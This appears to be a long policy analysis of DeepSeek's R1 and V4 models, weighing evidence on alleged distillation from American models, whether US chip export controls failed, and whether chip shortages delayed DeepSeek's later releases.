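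Later accounts dropped some of these limits. Just Security cited the February disclosures to argue that engineering alone did not explain R1's efficiency, although OpenAI's memo mainly concerned later conduct and Anthropic did not say when DeepSeek's activity took place. In April 2026 Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee that its own report had found it highly likely that DeepSeek made R1 from OpenAI models. Repeating the finding did not strengthen it, but he also said that independent reporting had corroborated it.

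### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek did not reply to requests for comment on the House report (Huot-Marchand 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*). It responded to the general charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published the revised R1 paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's web data contained AI-written text, but wrote that they had not intentionally added any text from OpenAI's models during the last phase of pretraining, when developers often use their best data.

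The denial is narrower than the charge. It covers reasoning examples from OpenAI, but not other kinds of answers, output from other companies' models, or the use of a rival's model as a grader. It also leaves open how DeepSeek turned V3's base model into an assistant. That matters for R1 because DeepSeek trained it on roughly 200,000 non-reasoning examples, some of which came from V3's assistant training data.

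DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can't check these statements. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also records DeepSeek's statement that it licenses private datasets from outside suppliers. *Nature*'s reviewers could judge the method but could not audit everything that went into the model. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* proposes mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits to address this.

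Two researchers nevertheless found the denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that it was as convincing as anything in a publication could be. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not be certain that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But other laboratories had tried to reproduce DeepSeek's recipe, and their results suggested to him that the recipe probably worked well enough without such examples.

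### Could R1 have learned to reason without a teacher?

The best technical argument against the charge that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's reasoning is R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek says it trained by reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions. If so, R1-Zero could have learned from the reasoning of OpenAI's models only through the text used to pretrain V3, its base model.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
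|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, %) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing, %) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (replies to general requests, %) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero came within two points of R1 in mathematics and beat it in science. It was far worse than R1 at editing code and answering general requests, tasks V3 already did well. DeepSeek had trained both V3 and R1 partly on written examples. If answers from American models helped R1, they probably did so through those examples and not through the reinforcement learning.

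The argument has a weak point, which is the base model. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen right answers that a model already produces some of the time. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. V3's base solved 15.6 percent of AIME problems before this training. On a problem it had that chance of solving, the probability of at least one right answer in a group would be:

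1 − (1 − 0.156)¹⁶ ≈ 93%

For a weaker model with a 1 percent chance, the probability is only 15 percent. DeepSeek saw something like this in its early experiments, where models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME. A strong base model was therefore essential, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3's pretraining text contained a great deal of worked reasoning. OpenAI's models may have written some of it.

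They are unlikely to have included o1, however, because V3's knowledge cutoff was July 2024 and OpenAI released o1-preview that September. DeepSeek also tested reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August, also before o1-preview. After about 10,000 rounds, the model solved 22.3 percent of the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-trained version.

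This shows that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning in a model that could not have learned from o1. It does not rule out help from older OpenAI models, whose answers were already widespread on the web. The model's score of 22.3 percent is also far below R1-Zero's.

### What follows if the charge is true

A laboratory that only distils will normally stay behind the teacher model. The six small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 all scored below it on every test for which DeepSeek published both results. Distillation also can't start until the teacher model is available, so an American company can lengthen its lead by keeping its best model private. But a laboratory can distil first and then train further by its own methods. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve its small models substantially, but left that work to others.

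Distillation also shortens the lead that chip controls are meant to protect. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. As an illustration, and not an estimate of anything DeepSeek bought, that much text would have cost about $260,000 at o1's price of $60 per million tokens. If a follower can acquire part of a new skill at that price, the leader's advantage in chips protects it less.

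The charge does little to explain DeepSeek's low reported cost, though. R1's reasoning stage took only about a twentieth as much chip time as training V3, so replacing that whole stage with copied answers would have saved very little. Copying also would not have reduced the arithmetic needed to pretrain a model of V3's size on 14.8 trillion tokens. It could have made V3 better for the same amount of arithmetic, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows by how much, and Just Security concedes that the gain from any such campaign is hard for outsiders to measure.

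Anthropic argues that people wrongly take China's rapid progress as proof that export controls don't work, when much of that progress depends on American models. It adds that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, and that this strengthens the case for restricting them. Just Security instead sees distillation as a way around the controls, because it lets a laboratory benefit from American computing power without owning the chips.

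Anthropic is right that a copied ability is poor evidence of what a laboratory could do alone. Its claim about chips is less persuasive, because the teacher model's answers come from the American company's own chips, and DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests that distillation can replace a great deal of reinforcement learning. A distiller still needs chips to pretrain a large base model and to serve its users, so the chip controls would still have some effect, but they would not protect the American lead by themselves. The US control on exporting closed models' weights would not do so either, since a distiller needs only the models' answers.

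If the charge is true, Washington would need to restrict access to American models as well as hardware. Just Security doubts that companies can do this alone, because a laboratory that gets caught currently faces almost no consequences. It proposes that the Commerce Department add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology, with financial sanctions to follow if they do not stop. But CSIS, quoted by Huot-Marchand, warned in March 2025 that it would be a great mistake to attribute DeepSeek's achievements to theft and propaganda, since the company had also made real technical breakthroughs.

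### Z.AI's delay in November 2026

If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, they should slow down when American companies get better at preventing it. Reuters reported a possible case in late November 2026, in an article The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not. An anonymous source partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The source also expected new American limits on renting chips abroad to delay the model further, perhaps into 2027.

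This is some evidence that the safeguards work, but it comes from one unnamed person, who called them only part of the cause. Very large models often run late for other reasons. Z.AI also kept releasing models, including GLM-5.4 that same week. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model a quarter of the size and described it as equal to models with 2 or 3 trillion parameters.

The delay is weak evidence about DeepSeek in 2024, because Z.AI is a different company and developers two years later were trying to teach different skills. R1's reinforcement learning relied mainly on problems whose answers a program could check quickly, and a teacher model is least necessary for those. DeepSeek did little of this training on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. Worked examples from a stronger model would save more time in software engineering, and most of the exchanges Anthropic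 counted in 2026 were aimed at coding and agents. A developer could therefore depend on distillation in 2026 even if DeepSeek had hardly needed it for R1. OpenAI could provide much better evidence by publishing the dates and volume of any queries it traced to DeepSeek before January 2025.

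## Did the releases show that export controls had failed?

DeepSeek's releases showed that the first American chip rule, issued in October 2022, had failed to keep China from buying chips close to the best in the world. They showed much less about the stricter rule of October 2023, because until then Nvidia could lawfully sell China the H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. By early 2025 the best evidence about the later controls came from reports of smuggling and of chips made for China's Huawei, and most of it was unfavourable to them.

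### The case that controls had failed

Twenty-seven months after the first rule, and after three revisions, a Chinese company released a model about as good as o1. By then, the Commerce Department's stated aim was to reduce the risk that China obtained the most advanced models at all. In *DeepSeek*, Froman (2025) asked several colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations what the release meant. Rush Doshi summarised the critics' argument that DeepSeek had either acquired chips despite the controls or innovated around them, and that in both cases the controls were less effective than they seemed.

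China had several ways to get computing power. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) pointed to a busy black market in restricted chips and to Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. The first rule also let Nvidia legally sell A800s and H800s to China. According to CSIS, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year when it could still ship those chips, although some of that money was for chips with little use in AI.

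Brookings thought the controls might be helping China. Companies with almost unlimited chips can improve a model by using more of them, so they have less reason to use each one efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers had to find ways to train with less computing power. Brookings expected China to eventually make its own leading chips and combine them with the efficient methods it had learned under the controls. Kat Duffy, one of the colleagues Froman consulted, said that most countries want useful AI soon more than they want the largest possible model. American pressure could therefore make China their leading supplier of cheap, energy-saving AI.

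The controls also cost American companies sales, and a Chinese customer that can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead, which helps fund a rival's development. Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, described this as Nvidia's argument when he interviewed Amodei in early 2025. If all these claims are right, American companies lost sales to a policy that barely delayed China, led its engineers to work more efficiently and strengthened its chip industry.

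### The case that controls were working slowly

Supporters of the controls replied that critics had overlooked a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had lawfully bought good chips before the government restricted them. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim wrote in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that if the Commerce Department had barred the H800 sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on chips like the H20, whose computing performance is 6.7 times lower than the H100's.

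A rough calculation shows what difference that would have made. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, so V3's training would have taken:

2.788 million H800-hours × 6.7 ≈ 18.7 million H20-hours

A cluster of 2,048 H20s would have needed just over a year to train V3, instead of eight weeks. About 13,700 H20s could have done it in eight weeks, and Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had, or had ordered, about 30,000. The calculation ignores differences in memory and in the links between chips, but it suggests that a better rule would have made training V3 slower and more expensive, not impossible.

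The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argued that even the 2023 rule had not had time to work, and it therefore called R1 "a single data point". Chinese companies could keep using the chips they already had, and a new generation takes two or three years to develop and deliver. The rule holds China to a fixed limit on chip performance while American chips keep improving. RAND wrote that leading companies were tripling performance with each generation. If that continued, a chip at the limit would be a third as fast as the best American chip after one generation and a ninth as fast after two.

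Amodei's argument was about the number of chips. He did not think the controls could keep a company from getting a few tens of thousands, because traders can hide a billion dollars of business. But he thought $10 billion would be hard to hide, let alone $100 billion. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. On this view, DeepSeek's chip stock was too small to test the controls.

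CSIS added that China's progress under the controls should be compared with its likely progress without them, and that without them China might already be ahead. This is the right comparison, but nobody in early 2025 had measured what China would otherwise have achieved, so CSIS's argument was not evidence that the controls had succeeded.

CSIS also responded to the complaint about lost sales, arguing that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip it didn't sell to China went to another buyer, usually an American one. Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive to take more of their money. This argument addresses immediate revenue, but not the worry that Huawei would gain customers. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, which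 he considered far too late to matter.

Amodei's claim that nobody designed the controls to stop a few tens of thousands of chips is hard to reconcile with the record. The 2022 rule restricted chips by performance, regardless of quantity, and officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on a chip from 2017. He was right that no government can stop every shipment, but officials had hoped the controls would achieve much more than he suggested.

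Supporters also argued that the controls had hardly begun to work and that they were already hurting China. The Foundation for American Innovation made both claims in the same article. The claims are compatible, since a policy's effects can start small and grow. But someone who holds both can dismiss a strong Chinese model as too early to count and still take a weak one as proof that the controls work.

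### Allen and Ball

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS study, agreed with critics that DeepSeek's success partly reflected the failure of the early controls. He thought the worst choice was to regulate aggressively but leave large loopholes and enforce the rules weakly, and he said much of what Washington had done fit that description. The bureau that enforces export controls on all American technology had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million.

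Allen still wanted to keep the controls, but he expected less from them than many supporters did. He wrote that they could at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, and that even extremely aggressive controls would not give America a lead of more than a year or two. Success also depended on preventing large-scale smuggling and on stopping Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC from producing a workable substitute for Nvidia's chips, both of which he called exceedingly difficult.

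Ball defended the controls as an attempt to deny China a large computing ecosystem. A country gets economic and military benefits from AI by running models for millions of people, which takes far more chips than training one. He thought the controls had never been likely to stop one company from reaching a given benchmark score, because the method behind reasoning models is an algorithm that other researchers can also discover.

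If Ball is right, R1's test scores are weak evidence of whether the controls worked, and DeepSeek's trouble serving its users is better evidence. The company stopped accepting new sign-ups after its app became popular and blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a shortage of computing capacity was much more likely. Ball's position is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's stated aim of keeping advanced models themselves out of China's hands. By that standard R1 was a setback, even if DeepSeek could not serve everyone who wanted to use it.

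### Which chips did DeepSeek have?

SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 50,000 Hopper chips combined three types, but some people took it to mean 50,000 H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggested that Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, had made this mistake on television. Amodei made the same mistake in interviews and later corrected it. The difference matters because Nvidia could lawfully sell China the other two types, at least for a time.

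| Chip | Estimated number | How DeepSeek could have got them |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Lawfully, in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Lawfully, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Lawfully |
| H100 | 10,000 | By smuggling, or through a company outside China |

By this estimate, five-sixths of the chips were types that DeepSeek could have bought lawfully. Amodei took the mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since otherwise DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. But CSIS cites a report that the H800 was so close to the H100 that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while both the A800 and H800 were available. The H800s may therefore show only that DeepSeek had no reason to break the law.

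The evidence that DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s is weak. CSIS, heise online and Amodei all relied on SemiAnalysis, which drew on anonymous sources, so their agreement adds no further evidence. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the H100s "must have been smuggled in some form" or bought by a Chinese shell company in another country, but he also said that none of this was confirmed. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. DeepSeek reported using H800s, but it could hardly have admitted to using H100s, because Nvidia was never allowed to sell them to China.

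DeepSeek did not need H100s for the training it described. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, about a fifth of its estimated stock. Some Chinese media claimed that it trained R1 on H100s, but DeepSeek later reported that R1's reasoning stage took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would have been only three days' work for the V3 cluster. These figures leave out failed runs and experiments, where extra chips of any kind would have been useful.

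Two later pieces of evidence are less decisive than they look. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted a sentence from Nvidia's records that V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours. The same sentence appears word for word in DeepSeek's own paper on V3, so Nvidia may simply have been repeating it. That November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* compared numerical traces in published models with the patterns that different chips produce. It matched an earlier DeepSeek model to the Hopper generation, but that includes both the H800 and the H100, so the match does not show which one DeepSeek used. It also linked DeepSeek's 2026 models to newer, restricted Blackwell chips, as an American official had alleged in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026),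 but DeepSeek made those models after R1.

The evidence that other people were smuggling H100s into China is better. Industry sources told CSIS that large operations were under way by early 2024. That year journalists at The Information, a technology news outlet, interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence that it had completed deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines before an inspection.

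These reports are a more direct test of the third assumption than R1 is, because they concern whether Chinese developers could still get enough restricted chips after a rule took effect. Amodei's estimate of $1 billion for 50,000 chips implies about $20,000 each. Even at twice that price, $100 million would buy 2,500 H100s, more chips than DeepSeek used for V3. If the reports are accurate, a single network could have supplied a cluster for a model of that kind after the 2023 rule. The eight networks together had proven deals worth at least $800 million, well below the $10 billion that Amodei thought would be hard to hide.

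Figures for Nvidia's sales to Singapore are much weaker evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation linked Singapore's 22 percent share of Nvidia's revenue to Chinese companies' use of chips over the internet. CSIS put the share at 18 percent for the latest financial year but noted that only 2 percent of revenue came from chips shipped there. Most of the chips billed to Singapore went elsewhere, and the billing figures don't show where.

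### Did scarcity cause the innovation?

The dates of DeepSeek's techniques don't show whether export controls caused them. Liang founded the company in 2023, after the first rule, so some controls were already in force when it invented them. Its skill at tuning computers was older and came from the fund High-Flyer. Liang said in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that many of the fund's original team had worked on AI.

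Looking at what each technique saves is more helpful. The H800's handicap was its slow links to other chips, so the controls are a good explanation for techniques that compensate for slow links.

| Technique | In use by | Connection with the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Custom communication software | V3, December 2024 | Strong: it reduces the delay from slow links |
| Mixture of experts | V2, May 2024 | Mixed: it saves arithmetic but sends more data over the links |
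| Compressed key-value cache | V2, May 2024 | Weak: it saves memory, which the 2022 rule did not limit |
| 8-bit arithmetic | V3, December 2024 | Weak: leading American laboratories already used it |

The communication software is the clearest case. Sebastian Elbaum, another of the colleagues Froman consulted, named it as one of the two optimisations that stood out, and said that newer Nvidia hardware would have made the work easier. But this software mostly recovered speed that an H100 cluster would have had from the start. The mixture-of-experts design accounted for almost all of V3's saving in chip time, and slow links made it harder to use. Any company that was short of chips or wanted to spend less would still have reason to use it.

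In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said the compressed cache began with a young researcher who had studied how other developers' designs were changing and thought of an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. Liang did not mention export controls in that account, but he said elsewhere in the interview that DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models from "limited resources", which gives the scarcity argument some support.

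Supporters of the controls quoted Liang's complaint about chip bans, from the same interview, as proof that the controls hurt. The complaint is good evidence that he wanted more chips, but it does not show how much the shortage slowed his company. He also said that anyone on the team could use the training cluster at any time without approval. Amodei thought DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies. These remarks need not conflict, because a company can have enough chips to try out new ideas but too few to train a much larger model or serve millions of people.

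CSIS used another of Liang's remarks to measure the harm, reporting that restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang attributes the difference to Chinese techniques lagging behind the best in the world, not to chips. He attributes a twofold gap to model design and training methods and another twofold gap to less efficient use of data, for a fourfold gap in total.

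V3's cost also suggests that scarcity did not have a large effect. Its saving was close to the industry's long-run trend, which came mostly from companies that export controls did not restrict. RAND argued that if having less computing power led to better innovation, small companies with few chips would be leading the field. The Foundation for American Innovation accepted that necessity had driven DeepSeek to look for tricks, but doubted that OpenAI or Meta would be better off giving up 90 percent of their chips.

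The controls backfired only if the efficiency they encouraged was worth more to China than the chips they denied it. Nobody in early 2025 had shown this. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, a later article, claimed only that scarcity had "likely incentivized" many Chinese innovations and that stronger controls correlated with faster Chinese chip production. Most likely, the controls influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, especially slow links between chips, but were not the main reason they worked on efficiency.

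### How much could one model prove?

Suppose that before R1 someone thought it equally likely that the controls were failing and that they were working slowly. Suppose also that R1 had an 80 percent chance of appearing if they were failing and a 60 percent chance if they were working slowly. These numbers are illustrations and not estimates. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's confidence after new evidence, gives:

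chance of failure after R1 = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

The person's confidence that the controls are failing rises by only seven points, because R1 was fairly likely in both cases. Other starting assumptions give different results:

| Chance of failure before R1 | Chance of R1 if controls work slowly | Chance of R1 if controls fail | Chance of failure after R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
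| 50% | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| 20% | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 84% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 80% | 89% |

Much of the disagreement in January 2025 was about the second column. Someone who had expected working controls to keep China well behind would have given R1 perhaps a 10 percent chance, and should have become much less confident in the controls when it appeared. Ball thought the controls were never likely to prevent such a model, so the fourth row is closer to his view. The danger is that people choose the number in this column after seeing the result. A supporter who in 2023 had promised a lead of several years could not fairly say in 2025 that R1 had been likely all along.

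The origin of the chips would have been more informative than the existence of the model. Take the first row again, and split each chance of R1 according to how DeepSeek got the chips it trained on:

| | If controls work slowly | If controls fail |
|---|---|---|
| R1 appears, trained on smuggled chips | 10% | 40% |
| R1 appears, trained on lawful chips | 50% | 40% |
| R1 appears at all | 60% | 80% |

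Proof that DeepSeek used smuggled chips would raise the chance that export controls had failed from 50 to 80 percent, while proof that it bought its chips lawfully would lower that chance to 44 percent, even though the model would be just as good. The evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and could have bought them lawfully, is a reason to put the chance below 57 percent.

More models would also help, but only if each gave new information. Each independent surprise like R1 multiplies the odds that the controls had failed by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or four-thirds. Someone who began at 50 percent confidence would need eight of them to reach 90 percent. V3 and R1 do not count as two, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3 with the same stock of chips.

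### What would have changed their minds?

A forecast is easier to trust if its author states in advance what would prove it wrong. Few people in this debate did so.

| Who | Position in early 2025 | What they said would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Controls may speed up China's progress | DeepSeek's claims about training costs turning out to be false |
| Amodei | Controls are working and matter more than before | No explicit test, but he said the outcome depended on whether China got millions of chips by 2026–2027 |
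| RAND | Early rules had gaps that better rules can close | Nothing |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Controls need more time | Nothing, though it predicted a clear and growing American lead in hardware |
| CSIS | Early controls partly failed, but they can still slow China | Large-scale smuggling, or a workable Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips |
| Ball | Controls limit a computing ecosystem, not single models | Nothing, though he said the gap could widen with Blackwell chips |
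| Doshi, in Froman | Too early to weaken the controls | "All the facts", without saying which |

The condition Brookings set was easy to meet and did not test its main claim. DeepSeek's account of V3's final training cost is believable, but V3 could have been just as cheap even if a shortage of chips had played no part. A better test would have compared DeepSeek's efficiency with that of equally skilled companies that had plenty of chips.

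Amodei's question about millions of chips was more useful because people could check the answer, and some of the evidence already existed. In October 2024, three months before his essay, reports revealed that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chip dies for Huawei. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Government officials later told CSIS that the number was more than 2 million and that Huawei had used shell companies to place the orders. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip needs two dies. About 75 percent of the chips survived assembly, and each had roughly 60 percent of an H100's performance at running models:

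2 million ÷ 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 450,000

Huawei's dies could therefore provide as much computing power for running finished models as about 450,000 H100s, if the company also had enough memory chips. That is more than twice the 200,000 H100s in xAI's Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster. Amodei might not have counted the Ascend chips, because they were much less attractive for training and he had written that China's own chips would not compete with American ones any time soon. But TSMC had made the dies in breach of American controls, and in the kind of quantity he thought would be hard to smuggle.

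## Did chip limits hold DeepSeek back after R1?

A shortage of chips probably slowed DeepSeek down after R1. V4, its next major version, came out 16 months after V3, and in the meantime DeepSeek wrote that one of its models had less knowledge than closed rivals because it was trained with less computing power. It is harder to say how much of the shortage came from US export controls. The US government changed the rules several times in those months, and the Chinese government was urging DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. Over the same period, another Chinese company, Moonshot, released a strong new model every six months.

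### What people expected to happen

If export controls work with a delay, their effect should have become visible after R1, as the H800s DeepSeek had bought lawfully aged. Amodei made the clearest predictions. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had joined them. He said that whether it stayed there depended on whether it could get chips "at a much larger scale". In his essay, he expected that the controls would leave the next generation of American clusters far ahead of DeepSeek's.

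He thought that in 2026 and 2027, the United States and China would both have AI powerful enough to transform science and military power if China got millions of chips. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time.

People who explained R1 in other ways had reason to expect other things:

| Explanation of R1 | What to expect in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
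| Export controls had failed | Chinese companies keep pace or catch up, and lack of chips does not noticeably delay them |
| Export controls were working slowly | DeepSeek falls further behind, for want of chips |
| V3's low cost was ordinary progress | DeepSeek keeps matching older American models with modest computing power, and spends any savings on bigger models |
| DeepSeek had copied American models | Its progress depends on access to those models |

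*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gave a version of the third view, arguing from V3 that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop models from improving. This claim is hard to test against the first two explanations because it is consistent with both slow and fast improvement.

### DeepSeek's record

V3 came out seven months after V2. In 2025 DeepSeek released updates to V3 in March and R1 in May, followed by V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. All four reused V3's base model. Turning V3.1 into V3.2, for example, took 944 billion more tokens of training (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025), about 6 percent of the number used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek's first new base model since V3 was V4, which it released as a preview on 24 April 2026.

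DeepSeek also seems to have fallen further behind. Epoch estimated that R1 was about four months behind the American frontier, whereas CAISI put V4 about eight months behind. The two organisations use different methods, so the lag may not have doubled. DeepSeek's own estimate for V4, based on reasoning tests, was three to six months.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the numbers needed to estimate the computing power behind the larger version, V4 Pro. It uses 49 billion parameters on each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

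6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about three times V3's total. The computing power used in the world's largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, or 8.5-fold over 16 months. DeepSeek therefore increased its training compute much more slowly than the leaders did.

It probably had enough chips for the final run, though. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that V3 needed 180,000 H800-hours for each trillion tokens. If V4 Pro's training made equally good use of its chips, it would have needed:

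180,000 × 33 × (49 ÷ 37) ≈ 7.9 million H800-hours

The 2,048 chips that trained V3 could have done this in a little over five months, and the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek owned could have done it in 33 days.

The experiments before a final run are the more likely bottleneck. At the three companies whose spending Denain and Wu examined, final runs made up 10 to 23 percent of the computing used for research and development. If DeepSeek's share was similar, V4 Pro and the research behind it would have occupied all 10,000 H800s for five to eleven months. DeepSeek also had to train a smaller version of V4 and serve a very large number of users. On these assumptions, a shortage of chips could easily have delayed it by several months.

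### Why V4 took so long

The earliest reports of a delay concerned R2, the expected successor to R1. TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025) repeated a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that a shortage of H20s had held the model back. The same sources said Liang was still dissatisfied with R2's performance. H20s are mainly suited to running finished models, so a shortage of them could better explain a launch postponed for lack of capacity than a disappointing model.

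In August, Olcott and Wu (2025) reported a different cause for R2's delay in the *Financial Times* article *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*. They wrote that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1. Three people familiar with the matter said that persistent technical problems during R2's training had made DeepSeek go back to Nvidia chips for training and keep Huawei's for inference. They said these problems were the main reason for the delay. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, DeepSeek could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site.

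If this account is right, American controls were only an indirect cause of the delay. They gave Beijing a strong reason to want Chinese companies off Nvidia chips, but DeepSeek tried Ascend because Beijing encouraged it to, and DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips to return to. The failed attempt also can't explain the whole delay, since DeepSeek had given it up by August 2025 and V4 appeared eight months later.

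The best evidence of a shortage comes from DeepSeek itself. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because of "fewer total training FLOPs" (arithmetic operations), and that DeepSeek planned to use more computing power for pretraining. It adds that closed models seemed to be widening their lead over open ones, partly because open developers used too little computing power for the training that follows pretraining. Companies seldom admit such weaknesses, so the account is credible. However, DeepSeek may have been using its chips for something else rather than running short of them. The service from which it estimated V3.2's running costs still used H800s, two years after Washington had barred their sale to China.

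There are several other possible explanations for the delay:

- **Harder targets.** DeepSeek redesigned V4 to handle texts of a million tokens. At that length V4 Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's arithmetic for each token and 10 percent of its key-value cache. Training was also unstable. The model's error kept jumping, and going back to an earlier saved copy helped only until the next jump. DeepSeek found two remedies that worked but wrote that it did not fully understand why.
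- **Strategy.** V3.1 combined step-by-step reasoning and quick answers in one model, which removed much of the need for a separate R2. DeepSeek had also described itself as a research company with no immediate plans to make money, so it had less reason than most to hurry.
- **Staff and data.** DeepSeek had only about 400 employees. KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) reported that labelling the training data had also taken longer than expected.

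The technical difficulties are the best documented of these, and they would have taken time to solve however many chips DeepSeek had. But more chips would have let it test more remedies at once. The emphasis on efficiency may itself have been a response to scarcity, since a model that needs less memory and arithmetic can serve more users on the same hardware. A lack of chips probably slowed an already difficult project.

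### Huawei's chips and the Blackwell allegation

DeepSeek kept preparing to use Chinese chips after the failed attempt. In a public post, the company said it had designed V3.1's number format for the next generation of domestic chips, as Goldman (2025) reported in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*. Before releasing V4, DeepSeek let Chinese chipmakers test it, but not Nvidia or its American rival AMD, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. The Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon then supported V4 on their hardware.

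Most of this concerns running a finished model. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that letting chips compute while they exchange data made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and that DeepSeek had checked the technique on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) describes how an outside team adjusted all of V4's parameters on a large Huawei system, but this was post-training, which usually takes far less computing power than pretraining. Neither paper is evidence that DeepSeek could have pretrained V4 on Huawei chips.

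DeepSeek's plans suggest that it expects to depend much more on Huawei's chips. It intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is more than three times the number of Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek had in early 2025. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan, which DeepSeek could still change.

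An unnamed American official alleged that DeepSeek trained a model on restricted Blackwell chips, and the analysis by Unemployment Labs suggests the same. If so, DeepSeek's shortage of good chips was less severe than its delay implies, and the export controls failed to keep some restricted chips from the company.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a design change that is consistent with the allegation but does not confirm it. For V3, DeepSeek limited how many servers each token could be sent to, because the H800's links were slow. It dropped that limit for V4. Chips with faster links would have made this possible, but so would the new technique for exchanging data during computation, which DeepSeek says can cope with slower links.

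### The rules moved during the test

A good test of the controls would have kept the rules fixed and waited. Washington instead changed what Chinese companies could get in both directions:

| Date | Change | Chinese access to American chips |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US government required a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| August 2025 | It granted licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
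| January 2026 | It began to consider sales of H200-class chips case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal | Looser |
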